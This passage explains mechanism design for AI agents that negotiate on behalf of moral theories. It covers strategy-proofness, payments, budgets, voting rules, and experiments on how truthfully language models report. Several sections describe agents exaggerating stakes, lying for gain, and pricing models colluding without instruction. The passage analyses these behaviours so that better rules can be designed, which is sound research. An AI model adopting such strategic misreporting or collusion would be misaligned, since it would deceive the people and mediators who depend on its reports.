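Most of the rules described so far reward some kind of lie. Instead of trying out more rules one at a time, the hospital can turn to proofs from mechanism design that cover every possible rule.

### The revelation principle

Many of these proofs rely on the revelation principle. It applies to any rule under which each agent tells the lie that serves it best, given how the others behave. According to the principle, some other rule produces the same outcomes and gives every agent a reason to tell the truth.

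Suppose Erika's piano is worth 0.3 to her and 0.7 to Peter. Under the midpoint rule, she asks for 0.45, he offers 0.55, and they trade at 0.50. If they instead hire a broker, the broker asks for their true values and then submits the prices they would have chosen themselves at those values. Erika gains nothing by telling the broker 0.4, because the broker would then ask for about 0.52, a price she could have asked for herself but chose not to.

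With the broker, Erika and Peter do best by reporting honestly, but they still miss the same sales as before because the broker now bluffs for them. The revelation principle is most useful for showing what no rule can achieve. If no rule that makes honesty the agents' best strategy can produce a result, then no rule that leads them to lie can produce it either.

All this assumes that the broker follows the announced procedure. If Erika suspects the broker will show her figure to Peter, she has a reason to lie again. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) lists a revelation principle for designers with limited ability to commit to a procedure as one of the field's developments in the past twenty years.

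### Random dictatorship

Under the broker's rule, honesty is Erika's best choice only if she expects Peter to be honest too. A strategy-proof rule is stronger because no agent can gain by a false report, whatever the others report. An agent under such a rule doesn't have to guess the other side's stakes, whereas Rights had to when it decided how far to exaggerate under Nash's rule.

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that choose a single option without using chance. If there are at least three options, each can win under some set of reports, and the agents might rank them in any order, then the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, which always choose one particular agent's favourite. Under every other rule of this kind, somebody gains by lying in at least one situation, though the theorem doesn't establish how common such situations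 are.

Letting a rule use a lottery helps a little. Gibbard proved in 1977 that such a rule, if it must choose any option that every agent ranks first, is strategy-proof only if it is a random dictatorship. A random dictatorship picks one agent, with probabilities that don't depend on the reports, and chooses that agent's favourite option. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) extends the conclusion to rules whose lottery can select a group of options instead of one.

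Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that a rule can't do better by asking agents how strongly they feel. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) summarises his finding as being that the only reasonable strategy-proof rules are still forms of random dictatorship.

In the hospital example, a fair coin would pick which agent decides all three issues. Neither agent has a reason to lie, because its report counts only if the coin picks it, and then it gets what it asks for. But Welfare's report that trials matter twice as much as consent never affects the outcome, so the agents can't trade. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0, so each gets 50 on average instead of 65, the same loss that mutual exaggeration caused. The agents would also have to commit to the result before the toss, because the loser would otherwise walk away and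 get 20.

Random dictatorship is just as bad at finding compromises between several theories. It would pick each theory with a probability equal to Kira's credence in it. The theory that counts only humans ranks the pork pie first, so Kira would eat it 40% of the time although she is 60% sure that this is wrong. The theory that simply prohibits pork has no single favourite, because it ranks the linguine and the curry equally. A common solution to such ties is random serial dictatorship, in which the first agent narrows the options to its favourites and the next agent chooses among those. Kira would then have a 47.5% chance of ordering the linguine and only a 12.5% chance of ordering the curry, which is the compromise that a bargaining parliament would probably choose.

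Moral theories are often neutral between options, and these ties create another problem for random dictatorship. Brandl and colleagues give an example with four agents and four options in which random serial dictatorship chooses two of the options with probability 5/12 each and the other two with probability 1/12 each. All four agents would prefer a coin toss between the first two. With at least four agents and four options, no method of extending random dictatorship to handle ties can treat all agents and all options alike, remain strategy-proof, and always avoid lotteries that every agent would trade for another.

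These theorems are less restrictive when the designer already knows something about the agents. Suppose the hospital knows that Welfare and Rights disagree on every issue and that trials and consent are the important ones. It could toss a coin to pick an agent, let that agent take either trials or consent, give the other issue to the other agent, and toss again to decide who gets public reporting. Each agent can expect 65, and neither can gain by lying, because one simply takes the issue it prefers and the other reports nothing.

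This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem, which covers only rules that always respect unanimous preferences. If both agents wanted full public reporting, as in the earlier variant of the example, the second toss would deny them it half the time. Each would then get 65 instead of 70. If both cared most about trials, the agent that chose would get 65 and the other 35, which is no better on average than random dictatorship.

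### Paying for influence

Payments can also give agents a reason to report honestly. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, agents report what each outcome is worth to them in money, the rule selects the outcome with the highest total, and each agent pays for the loss its presence causes the others. If three bidders value an item at $40, $65 and $90, the third wins and pays $65, because the item was worth that much to the second bidder.

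Suppose each point in the hospital example is worth $1. Welfare wins on trials and pays $30, which is what the issue was worth to Rights. Rights wins on consent and also pays $30, which is what that issue was worth to Welfare. Exaggeration no longer helps, because if Welfare reported a stake of 65 in consent, it would win the issue but pay $60 for something worth $30 to it.

Whoever wins the toss for public reporting pays $10, so the payments total $70. The hospital can't simply return this money to the agents, because if Welfare received what Rights paid for consent, Welfare would have a reason to overstate its own stake in consent and drive up the price. If the money is wasted, each agent ends up with only 30, less than under random dictatorship.

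Giving the money to a good cause would solve the problem for ordinary bidders, but not for Welfare, which represents total welfare. By Welfare's standards, a payment that helps patients is hardly a loss, so it could exaggerate freely and count the fine as a donation. A currency can keep an agent honest only if the agent's ethical position gives it a reason to regret spending that currency.

The rule also assumes that an agent's result is the value of the outcome minus the payment, with a dollar worth the same to everyone. Economists call such preferences quasi-linear. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) lists them among the conditions for the guarantee. If a dollar mattered a thousand times less under Rights' theory than under Welfare's, Rights would honestly bid a thousand times as much and win everything. If Rights represented an absolute prohibition, no sum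 would express its stake. Payments would then make the reports honest without solving the problem of fanaticism.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant's marketplace comes closer to using a real currency, since each theory's representative has a share of the person's resources. A representative that spends money to win an argument can't give that money to its favourite causes. This works well for theories with causes to fund, but less well for a theory that consists mainly of prohibitions.

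### When the agents can walk away

Payments can also create a deficit, as in the piano sale. If the piano is worth 0.3 to Erika and 0.7 to Peter, a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule has Peter pay 0.3 and Erika receive 0.7. Neither can gain by lying, but somebody else has to supply the missing 0.4, which equals the entire gain from the sale.

Roger Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no design fully avoids this kind of problem when a buyer and a seller have independent private values and neither can be sure in advance that a sale would benefit both. Any rule that brings about every beneficial sale must give somebody a reason to lie, force somebody to take part or require money from outside, even if honesty only has to be each party's best reply to the other's honesty. They also showed that, in the piano example, no voluntary rule without a subsidy does better on average than the broker's.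 Erika and Peter lose 16% of the possible gains because they can keep their secrets and are free to leave.

The theorem is about sales for money, so it applies to moral bargaining only by analogy. The analogy is weak in the original hospital example because both agents know that an acceptable deal exists. Tossing a coin for every issue gives each of them 50, and no deal gives each 20. If each agent's no-deal value were private and might be as high as 70, they would be in much the same position as Erika and Peter. Either could claim to be close to leaving, and the other couldn't tell whether any deal was acceptable to both.

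### Voting in the moral parliament

Newberry and Ord propose that the moral parliament use proportional chances voting, in which each delegate casts one vote and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If the delegates voted without talking first, this would be a random dictatorship. No delegate could do better than to vote for its favourite option, and there would be no compromise.

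But Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain before they vote, which is why they reject the name "random dictator". As in Bostrom's sketch, the lottery gives even a majority a reason to make deals. Bargaining makes compromise possible but also brings back the incentive to lie. Suppose Welfare and Rights have 50 delegates each. If they reach no agreement, each delegation votes for its own programme and can expect 50 points. Each gains 15 points from the honest trade but can try to gain more by exaggerating or feigning a commitment. Feigning is even more tempting than before, because a breakdown now leaves an agent with 50 points instead of 20.

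The delegates also have to keep their promises. If Welfare's delegates vote for the compromise while Rights' delegates secretly vote for their own programme, Rights can expect 82.5 and Welfare 32.5. If both sides break the agreement, each can expect 50 again. Software could make such agreements binding, but someone has to build that in.

A lottery can also pick an option that almost everyone dislikes. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord stipulate that the delegates bargain and vote as if the lottery were real, even though the option with the most votes wins. They concede that members of a real parliament would realize this, "at least over time". They suggest using the same kind of stipulation to remove the incentive to misrepresent preferences.

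The pretence of a lottery would be hard to keep up with real AI agents. In a real lottery, an option with 10% of the votes each time would have less than a 1% chance of losing 44 times in a row, so agents that keep records could work out that the lottery was probably fake. They might also read the code or the system's documentation. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that language models sometimes named a well-known allocation rule in their reasoning, although the prompt had only described the procedure. The proposal to mislead the delegates is public, so a model's training data may well include it.

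Once the delegates learn the real rule, minorities lose their protection. In Bostrom's example of a person with 90% credence in egoism, the egoist delegates would have no reason to concede anything. In Kira's parliament, the 30 delegates who care about pigs but not clams and the 20 who oppose eating pork could choose the linguine by 50 votes to 40, without offering anything to the 10 who also care about clams.

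Ignorance is an even weaker answer to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. To be honest about their stakes, the delegates would have to believe that no lie could help them, which would be false under almost any rule worth using. They could be told, falsely, that a lottery will pick one of them as dictator. But then they would have no reason either to lie about their lower priorities or to report them accurately, and the parliament needs those priorities to find a compromise. The hospital could avoid these problems by actually running the lottery and accepting an occasional unpopular result, but it would still have to deal with dishonest bargaining.

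### How language models respond to these rules

The theorems show when a lie can benefit an agent. They don't show that the agent will find that lie, or that it will be honest when lying can't help, and people often lie even then. Hoshino and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in small markets where five applicants ranked five places, such as jobs or schools. The models knew everyone's preferences, which made it as easy as possible to find a beneficial lie. The researchers ran each combination of rule, setting, model and preferences 100 times.

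One of the rules was deferred acceptance, in which applicants apply to their first choice, each place provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest, and rejected applicants apply to their next choice until there are no new rejections. The rule is strategy-proof for applicants. A modified version, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, can give applicants better places, but they can sometimes gain by lying. In top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof, applicants in effect swap their priorities at different places.

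| Rule | Strategy-proof for applicants? | Honest reports by models | Honest reports by people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 56–96% |

The models were more honest under the strategy-proof version of deferred acceptance than under the adjusted one, as expected from theory, while people showed the opposite pattern. These figures come from markets in which lying could help an applicant under the adjusted version, and the models received the same instructions as the people. The other comparisons with people are less closely matched. The models also lied often under the Boston mechanism, which makes each acceptance final at once, so applicants can lose out by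 wasting their first choice on a popular place. Those who lied tended to get better places.

The exceptions suggest that a rule's complexity also matters. Gemini reported honestly less often under top trading cycles, where lying never helps, than under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, where it sometimes does. Models that lied under the adjusted rule often did worse as a result. Models were also slightly less honest when the applicants were looking for jobs than when they were applying to schools or nurseries, most noticeably with GPT-5.2.

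Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 auctions per model under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment rule, with bidders who valued the item at amounts such as 40, 65 and 90. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 every time. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B bid exactly 90 only once, and its other winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a rule's guarantee of honesty doesn't automatically carry over to language models. But the inaccurate bids look more like imprecision than strategy. The item always went to the bidder who valued it most, and the winner's own bid doesn't affect the price, so the model gained nothing from them.

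Voting would be a closer test of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark of 600 elections in which a program checks every ballot a model could cast and identifies the false ones that would get the model a better result. So far they have published only baselines for calibrating the test, with no results from language models.

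None of these experiments involved ethical positions or bargaining before the reports. The models may also have learned the standard advice about famous rules in training, so they might do worse with a new rule written for a moral parliament. Strategy-proofness also protects only against lies by agents acting alone. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* describes research in which language models that set prices charged more than the competitive level without being told to collude.

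### Preferences that change with the prompt

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) argues that Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments fail for language models because one model can have different preferences under different prompts. Suppose a model prefers outcome X under its actual prompt but would prefer Y under another. In the proof, the model reports the preferences it would have had under the other prompt, and Guo concludes that the model can gain from this lie.

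The proof contains a mistake, however. It reverses the sign of the payment, so an agent receives money for harming the others. In an auction with bidders who value an item at $65 and $90, the winner would receive the amount of the other bid instead of paying it. The bidder with the $65 value could then bid $100 and get both the item and $90. This rule gives agents a reason to lie whether or not their preferences depend on a prompt.

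With the correct sign, an agent's final result equals the total value of the outcome to everyone, minus an amount that the agent can't affect. An honest report leads the rule to choose the outcome with the highest total, so the agent can't do better by reporting the preferences from another prompt.

Prompts still matter because they determine what an honest report is. If one prompt gives Rights a stake of 30 in animal trials and another gives it 90, payments can make the agent truthfully report whichever figure it was given, but they can't show which prompt represents the theory of rights correctly. If the operator changes the prompt after the agent has reported, a different report might have served the agent better under the new prompt, even though the original was honest when the agent made it.

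Guo recommends using "obviously strategy-proof" rules instead, under which, at the moment of choice, the worst result of acting honestly is at least as good as the best result of deviating. The argument against payments doesn't support this advice, but the matching experiment gives some reason to prefer simple rules, since the models were almost perfectly honest under random serial dictatorship. For Welfare and Rights, though, that rule means a coin flip decides which of them chooses the outcome, and each would lose 15 points as a result.

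## Limiting exaggeration with budgets or by reading values directly

Random dictatorship keeps agents honest only because it ignores how much they care about each issue. A budget lets them express how much they care, within a limit. Suppose the hospital gives Welfare and Rights 100 points each to divide among the three issues. Each issue goes to the agent that bids more points on it, with a coin toss for ties. Neither agent can claim that every issue is infinitely important, because bidding points on animal trials leaves it fewer to bid on consent.

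If both agents bid their true stakes, they reach the usual deal, worth 65 to each. But suppose Rights expects Welfare to be honest and bids to beat it.

| | Animal trials | Consent rules | Public reporting | True value of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare's honest bid | 60 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Rights' false bid | 61 | 31 | 8 | 90 |

Rights outbids Welfare by one point on both important issues and gives up the minor one. This lie gains Rights 25 points, compared with almost 10 from its best false report of stakes under Nash's rule. Welfare can do the same by bidding 31, 61 and 8. If both lie this way, Rights wins on trials, Welfare wins on consent, and they toss a coin for public reporting. Each then wins the important issue it values less and can expect 35 points, fewer than the 50 it could expect from tossing a coin for every issue.

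No pair of fixed bids is stable in this game. An agent has a reply worth at least 70 to almost any bid it can predict. The two agents' results can't add up to more than 130, so one of them always wants to change its bid, and both have to bid unpredictably. Game theorists call such contests Colonel Blotto games, after an imaginary officer who must divide an army among several battlefields.

The third issue, public reporting, causes the trouble. *A Simple Mechanism for Resolving Conflict* (Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer, 2009) points out that an agent with only two issues can never do better than to put its whole budget on the one it values more. If public reporting were not on the agenda, Welfare would bid 100 on trials, Rights would bid 100 on consent, and each would win what it most wants. Both bids would be exaggerated, but the outcome would be the same as with honest ones.

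Adjusted Winner, a procedure Brams and Taylor designed for disputes such as divorces, reduces the gain from lying. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) describes how each item first goes to the higher bidder. Whichever side is ahead then gives the other parts of its winnings until both have the same number of points, each measured by its own bids. After bidding 61, 31 and 8, Rights would have to give Welfare a 68% chance of winning on trials. The lie would bring Rights about 70 instead of 90, and Welfare would get 51. Rights could still get almost 75 by nearly copying Welfare's bid. Aziz and colleagues prove that this procedure may also lack a stable pair of bids. With a suitable tie-breaking rule, however, stable pairs always exist, and they preserve at least three-quarters of the total value that honest bids would produce.

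### How people play the points game

Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer tested the points game on 162 students, who played 50 rounds in randomly matched pairs. Each student had six votes to divide among two, three or six issues. The issues were worth different amounts of money, adding up to €6, and students knew only their own values.

With two issues, 40% of students put all their votes on their preferred issue in the first round, and almost 90% did so in the last. With three, the best strategy was usually to exaggerate how much more they valued one issue than another. For instance, a student who valued the issues at €3, €2 and €1 should bid 4, 2 and 0 votes in equilibrium, whereas an honest bid would be 3, 2 and 1. Honest bidding became rarer over time, but the pairs' combined earnings stayed close to the maximum. The gains came mainly from bids that put at least as many votes on a more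 valued issue as on a less valued one.

So a lie that keeps the issues in their true order may do little harm. Rights' bid of 61, 31 and 8 reversed the order of its two main issues, which was safe only because Rights knew Welfare's priorities. The students didn't know their partners' priorities. Those of opposing moral theories are easier to predict, so the experiment is likely to overstate how well budgets would work for such theories.

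Strategies that reverse the order of a player's values seem harder to learn than strategies that follow it, at least for people. *An Experiment on Non-Zero Sum Colonel Blotto Games* (Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer, 2015) studied games in which the equilibrium sometimes requires a player to commit less to a battlefield it values more. Few people played the equilibrium at first. Players learned a lot with practice, but more in games where the equilibrium followed the order of their values.

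### Storable votes and quadratic voting

Storable votes apply the same idea to committees. Each member gets one vote per issue but may save votes on some issues and cast them on others. *Democracy for Polarized Committees* (Casella, Laslier and Macé, 2017) studies committees in which a majority and a minority disagree on every issue, so the majority would always win under ordinary voting. With storable votes, the minority can win a few issues by concentrating its votes on them, provided that the majority can't predict which ones. In the paper's laboratory experiment, minorities won 25% of issues when they were half the majority's size and 33% when they were two-thirds of its size. Players often departed from the equilibrium, but this made little difference as long as the minority concentrated its votes unpredictably.

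Letting delegates put several votes on one issue could protect small delegations in a moral parliament without pretending that a lottery decides the outcome. In Bostrom's example, with 90 egoist and 10 utilitarian delegates, this would require at least ten issues. The utilitarians could then put 100 votes on one issue and beat the egoists if the egoists spread their votes evenly. But the utilitarians want to win the issues that matter most to them, and the egoists probably expect them to contest those. Casella and colleagues note that voters with private, unrelated priorities can put more votes on what they care about. When the other side knows their priorities, they have to place their votes partly at random.

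Under quadratic voting, casting v votes on an issue costs v² points, so each extra vote costs more than the last, and a voter has reason to buy votes in proportion to its stakes. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a proof by Lalley and Weyl that only this pricing rule leads to efficient decisions whatever the voters' values are. But the proof assumes that voters take the price of influence as given, which is more plausible for a large electorate than for two agents. If Welfare spent 100 points honestly, it would buy about 8.8 votes on trials, 4.4 on consent and 1.5 on public reporting. Rights could spend just under 100 points on 8.9 votes on trials and 4.5 on consent, and again get 90.

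Quadratic voting also rewards voters for splitting their points across several accounts. One account with 100 points can buy 10 votes on an issue, while four accounts with 25 points each can buy 20 in total. *Toward Web 4.0* warns that this becomes an acute problem when AI agents can easily create accounts.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) illustrates how moral theories can split too. Suppose utilitarianism has 60% credence and deontology 40%, each theory's budget equals its credence, and each can cast votes equal to the square root of its budget. Utilitarianism wins with 0.77 votes to deontology's 0.63. But if somebody divides deontology into two versions with 20% credence each, the two versions can cast 0.89 votes between them and win, although nobody's view of the case has changed. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same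 budget and multiplying its votes by its credence.

### Linking many decisions

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) proved in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* that the efficiency lost to private information becomes negligible if agents settle enough similar decisions together. Their rule makes each agent report large and small stakes as often as it should expect to have them, which is stricter than only limiting the total it can report.

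Suppose Welfare and Rights disagree about 100 decisions they have to settle. Each decision is equally likely to be important or unimportant to each agent, and winning it is worth 2 points if it is important and 1 if it isn't. If only one agent calls a decision important, the hospital sides with that agent. Otherwise it tosses a coin. If there were no limit on how often the agents could call a decision important, both would do so every time and average 0.75 points per decision.

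Now the hospital requires each agent to label exactly 50 decisions important. Labeling a decision important raises the agent's chance of winning it by 50 percentage points, which is worth 1 point if the decision really is important and half a point if it isn't. The agent therefore does best by using its 50 labels honestly. Each agent's average rises to almost 0.875.

It falls slightly short because an agent might have 54 important decisions and only 50 labels for them. On average, an agent must mislabel about 4 decisions in 100, but only about 40 in 10,000. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of forced lies shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions. *A note on linked bargaining* gives a more refined rule for two bargainers under which the losses shrink exponentially. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, later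 had to loosen one of the original bounds, but the theorem still holds. According to Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer, participants in a laboratory test by Engelmann and Grimm captured nearly all the possible gains.

The rule suits moral theories in some ways. It needs neither money nor a common unit, and an agent that reports as truthfully as the labels allow can expect nearly its full share whatever the others do. If the agents are patient, the decisions can also be spread over time, with each agent using up its labels as it goes.

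But to set the budgets, someone has to know how often each agent's stakes are high. If Rights convinced the hospital that all its decisions were important, while Welfare still had only 50 labels, Rights would average 1.125 points per decision and Welfare 0.5. Agents would therefore have an incentive to exaggerate when the budgets are set instead of in individual decisions, and a moral theory has no past dealings that could show how large its budget should be. The hospital could give every agent the same number of labels, but this is a form of normalisation, so Baker's objection to giving Dudeism as much influence as Singer would apply.

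The general theorem also assumes that one agent's stakes are independent of the other's and don't follow a predictable pattern across decisions. With only two labels, predicting the other agent's labels doesn't help, but with finer labels it can. Suppose the hospital requires each agent to assign stakes of 60, 30 and 10 to the three original issues in some order. If Rights knows that Welfare will be honest, it can give consent 60, public reporting 30 and animal trials 10. It then wins on consent and reporting and gets 70 instead of 65. This gain of 5 points is much smaller than the 25 it could gain by choosing its bids freely.

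If agents may walk away, they must also accept or reject the whole package. Jackson and Sonnenschein warn that an agent allowed to exit each decision separately could lie selectively and then leave the deals that went badly.

### Moral theories trained as rival voters

Ecoffet and Lehman built an early version of a moral parliament in software, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Each moral theory was a separate neural network with its own voting budget. At every step, the networks drew on their budgets to vote for or against each possible action, and a single agent took the action with the highest total after weighting by credence. Each network learned to vote in whatever way led to the best results according to its own theory.

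The agent moved around small grids based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to hit several people. In the simplest version, the agent could stand on a switch to divert the trolley towards one person instead of X people, with X between 1 and 10. The utilitarian network lost a point for every person harmed. The deontological one lost a point only if the agent diverted the trolley.

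Whichever theory had more credence got its way, whatever X was, even though utilitarianism has little at stake when X is only slightly above 1. One would expect it to need high credence to prevail in that case, and less as X grows. Both networks had learned to spend their entire budget on their preferred action, because points they saved were worthless once the episode ended. A budget discouraged exaggeration only if the theory had something else to spend it on.

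When each episode contained two trolley problems, the networks did have a reason to save points, because they didn't know during the first problem how many people would be in danger in the second. If few people were at risk in the first, the theories held back points for the second, so the stakes began to influence the result.

Another experiment added a compromise, which was to divert the trolley towards two people. The agent could also push a large man into the trolley's path or let it hit X people.

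| | Push the man | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is nearly as good as pushing the man according to utilitarianism, and much less bad according to deontology. But the agent never chose it, apart from minor artifacts of training. The theory with slightly more credence could always outvote the other, so it gained nothing by voting for its second choice.

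Ecoffet and Lehman suspected that the networks had too much information about their opponents, so they trained each one against opponents that might be utilitarian, deontological or "altered deontological", a made-up theory in which diverting the trolley is worse than pushing the man. When utilitarianism later faced ordinary deontology, the agent sometimes chose the compromise. This fits the hospital example, where Rights could exploit its budget because it knew Welfare's priorities. *Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that report preferences to a planner. An agent that doesn't know whether overstating or understating will help may prefer to tell the truth, because a lie in the wrong direction leaves it worse off.

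The evidence for both corrections is weak. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version only once, and the results of both experiments kept shifting during training. In unstable cases, they published the snapshot they judged most representative of the equilibrium. When they combined repeated decisions with a possible compromise, training never settled. Still, the experiments are direct evidence that agents speaking for moral theories can learn to exaggerate without anyone telling them to, although these agents had no language and could exaggerate only through their votes.

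### Computing votes from learned values

Ecoffet and Lehman's other method, variance voting, doesn't ask the theories to vote. It calculates their votes from the values that the networks have learned. For theory i, the vote for action a in situation s is

Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε)

Here Cᵢ is the credence in the theory, and Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the theory expects things to turn out if the agent takes action a and then follows the joint policy. μᵢ(s) is the average of those values over all k available actions, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The remaining term measures how much the theory usually has at stake:

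σᵢ² = the average over situations of (1/k) × Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))²

The agent takes the action with the highest total. Because σᵢ² is an average over many situations, a theory has more influence when its stakes are high by its own standards and less when they are low. Multiplying all of a theory's values by ten does not change its influence.

A simplified version of the first trolley problem illustrates the effect. It has a single choice, and X is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10. With equal credence in the two theories, the formula favors diverting the trolley when X is above about 6.2. The threshold falls to about 4.5 with 60% credence in utilitarianism and rises to about 8.8 with 40%. In the actual gridworlds, variance voting also responded to the stakes, and it chose the compromise when the two credences were fairly close.

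Ecoffet and Lehman show that, under simplifying assumptions, a theory with a budget would cast the same votes as in variance voting if it had to vote in proportion to its real preferences and could choose only the scale. Variance voting therefore improves on budget voting by removing theories' freedom to misrepresent their preferences.

A theory's learned values can still be wrong. In another gridworld, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. A standard learning method gave the lie a high utilitarian value because it calculated that value as if utilitarianism would also control the next move. Deontology then often outvoted utilitarianism, so the agent lied without saving anyone, which was no better than doing nothing by utilitarian standards and worse by deontological ones. The exaggerated stake came from the training method, not from strategic misrepresentation.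 Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by training the networks on what the joint policy actually did next.

### The doomsday option

Variance voting has a more serious weakness. Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent a third option that harms a huge number of people.

| | Divert towards one person | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

The agent never chose doomsday, but adding the option often changed its decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The possible loss of 300 points greatly increases the variance of utilitarianism's values, so the difference between harming one person and harming X people becomes trivial by comparison. Deontology's variance rises much less. In the single-choice version, with ten people on the track, the agent needs about 37% credence in utilitarianism to divert the trolley without the doomsday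 option and about 78% with it. Adding the option did not affect the theories' original votes, which were cast from a budget.

Deleting options that every theory rejects would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a third theory that favours doomsday would bring the option back, even if its credence were tiny. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences has this problem unless it makes one theory a dictator.

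This lets negotiators manipulate the result without misstating any stakes. If Rights could add options to the agenda, it might propose one that would be catastrophic for total welfare but only bad for rights. Welfare would then use up much of its influence opposing a plan that nobody wanted. A hospital that used variance voting would therefore have to control who may propose options as well as what the agents say about them.

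Some later designs for machines with several moral theories don't use votes. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) builds on a procedure that checks whether one would regret an action under each of its possible outcomes. An outcome counts against an action if it violates a theory that another action would have been less likely to violate. An agent would gain nothing by calling a violation a thousand times worse, since only the fact and probability of the violation count, but the procedure would also ignore real differences in seriousness.

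In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) keep the weighted sum but adjust each theory's credence to the circumstances. In their example, a small firefighting robot must choose between saving an unconscious patient and a store of scarce insulin. They reduce utilitarianism's weight for the insulin option because the robot can't reliably predict how many lives the insulin would save. With strategic agents, this adjustment would add another thing to lie about, since a utilitarian delegate could gain by overstating its confidence in its predictions.

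### Reading a language model's stakes

The hospital could try to read a language model's stakes in the same way, most easily from the model's instructions. If Rights' operator has written down stakes of 30, 60 and 10, a trusted mediator could read both agents' instructions, calculate the honest deal and give each of them 65. Neither model would have a chance to lie. But an operator who expected this would have a reason to write 55, 35 and 10 instead, which under Nash's rule would give the position 73 by its real stakes. The mediator would find nothing wrong, because the model would be reporting exactly what its instructions contained. Many instructions also contain no figures, so the mediator would have no stakes to read from them directly.

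Another approach is to ask before the model has a reason to lie. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent's belief before it learns how its report will be used from the report it later gives. In one experiment, the researchers recorded a model's initial confidence in its answer, then asked it for a final figure under a neutral request and under two different rules. A hospital could likewise record a model's estimate of the stakes before telling it how the estimate will be used. This would work less well if the model expected a negotiation, and the first answer is still the model's own report rather than a direct reading of its values.

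Researchers can also look inside a model, but they are far from finding anything like Ecoffet and Lehman's learned values. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) reports an exploratory audit of a small model's internal features during its responses to ethical prompts. The audit clustered the features and sorted the clusters by keywords in their descriptions. About 10–13% of the features were in moral clusters and 26–28% in clusters about the situation, while 58–62% remained unclassified. Even a complete classification would show only which topics the features relate to. To replace Rights' report, the hospital would need to know that consent has twice the weight of animal trials in the position Rights represents, which may differ from the model's own values.

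Accurate stakes wouldn't guarantee a good deal either. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), a language model played three representatives who each wanted the best result for their own group. One requested a plan, another chose which plan to put to a vote, and all three had to approve it. The proposer could see everyone's payoffs, but the groups agreed on a plan that benefited them all in only 6 of 60 games. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan, the number of games with such an agreement rose to 31. Two of the four available plans benefited everyone, so a proposer picking at random would have offered a good plan half the time. The proposers had apparently been choosing plans that favoured their own group, although the others could veto them. Voters rejected all 83 plans under which their group would have lost points.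 A mediator that can read the stakes may therefore get better results by proposing a deal itself than by showing the stakes to the agents.

### Dealing with the same agent again

Repeated negotiation can give AI negotiators a reason to be honest without inspection. Suppose Welfare and Rights play the 100-point game many times, and Welfare will insist on coin tosses for every issue forever if it catches Rights lying. Rights can gain 25 points by lying once, but loses 15 in every later negotiation. If Welfare is sure to notice the lie, Rights has no incentive to lie as long as each negotiation has at least a 62.5% chance of being followed by another.

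But Welfare may not notice. It can see Rights' bids of 61, 31 and 8 but not its true stakes, and a theory of animal rights might well put 61 on animal trials. A long record helps more than any single bid. If Rights calls 90 out of 100 decisions important, and comparable agents call about half important, Welfare has reason to be suspicious even without knowing Rights' true stakes in any one decision. Jackson and Sonnenschein's rule in effect enforces this check in advance.

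A long record also exposes an honest agent's priorities. After enough negotiations, Rights can predict that Welfare will bid about 60 on trials and 30 on consent, and so can outbid it by a point on each. So in the points game, a reputation for honesty is useful only if the other side also has a reputation it could lose.

That is harder to ensure with software than with people. The operator of a distrusted agent can rename it, change its instructions or open a new account, much as a quadratic voter can split itself into four. A record of past honesty would have to follow the operator as well as the agent, and other parties would need to treat agents without a record cautiously enough that the operator would gain nothing by starting again.

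## What language-model negotiators have been seen to do

An agent may fail to notice that it could gain by lying, or may lie when it gains nothing. Researchers have watched language models bargain over jobs, houses and shared resources, and have counted some of their lies. Most of these negotiations were not about ethics, but they show how models behave when the other side can't check their claims.

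### Lies in business negotiations

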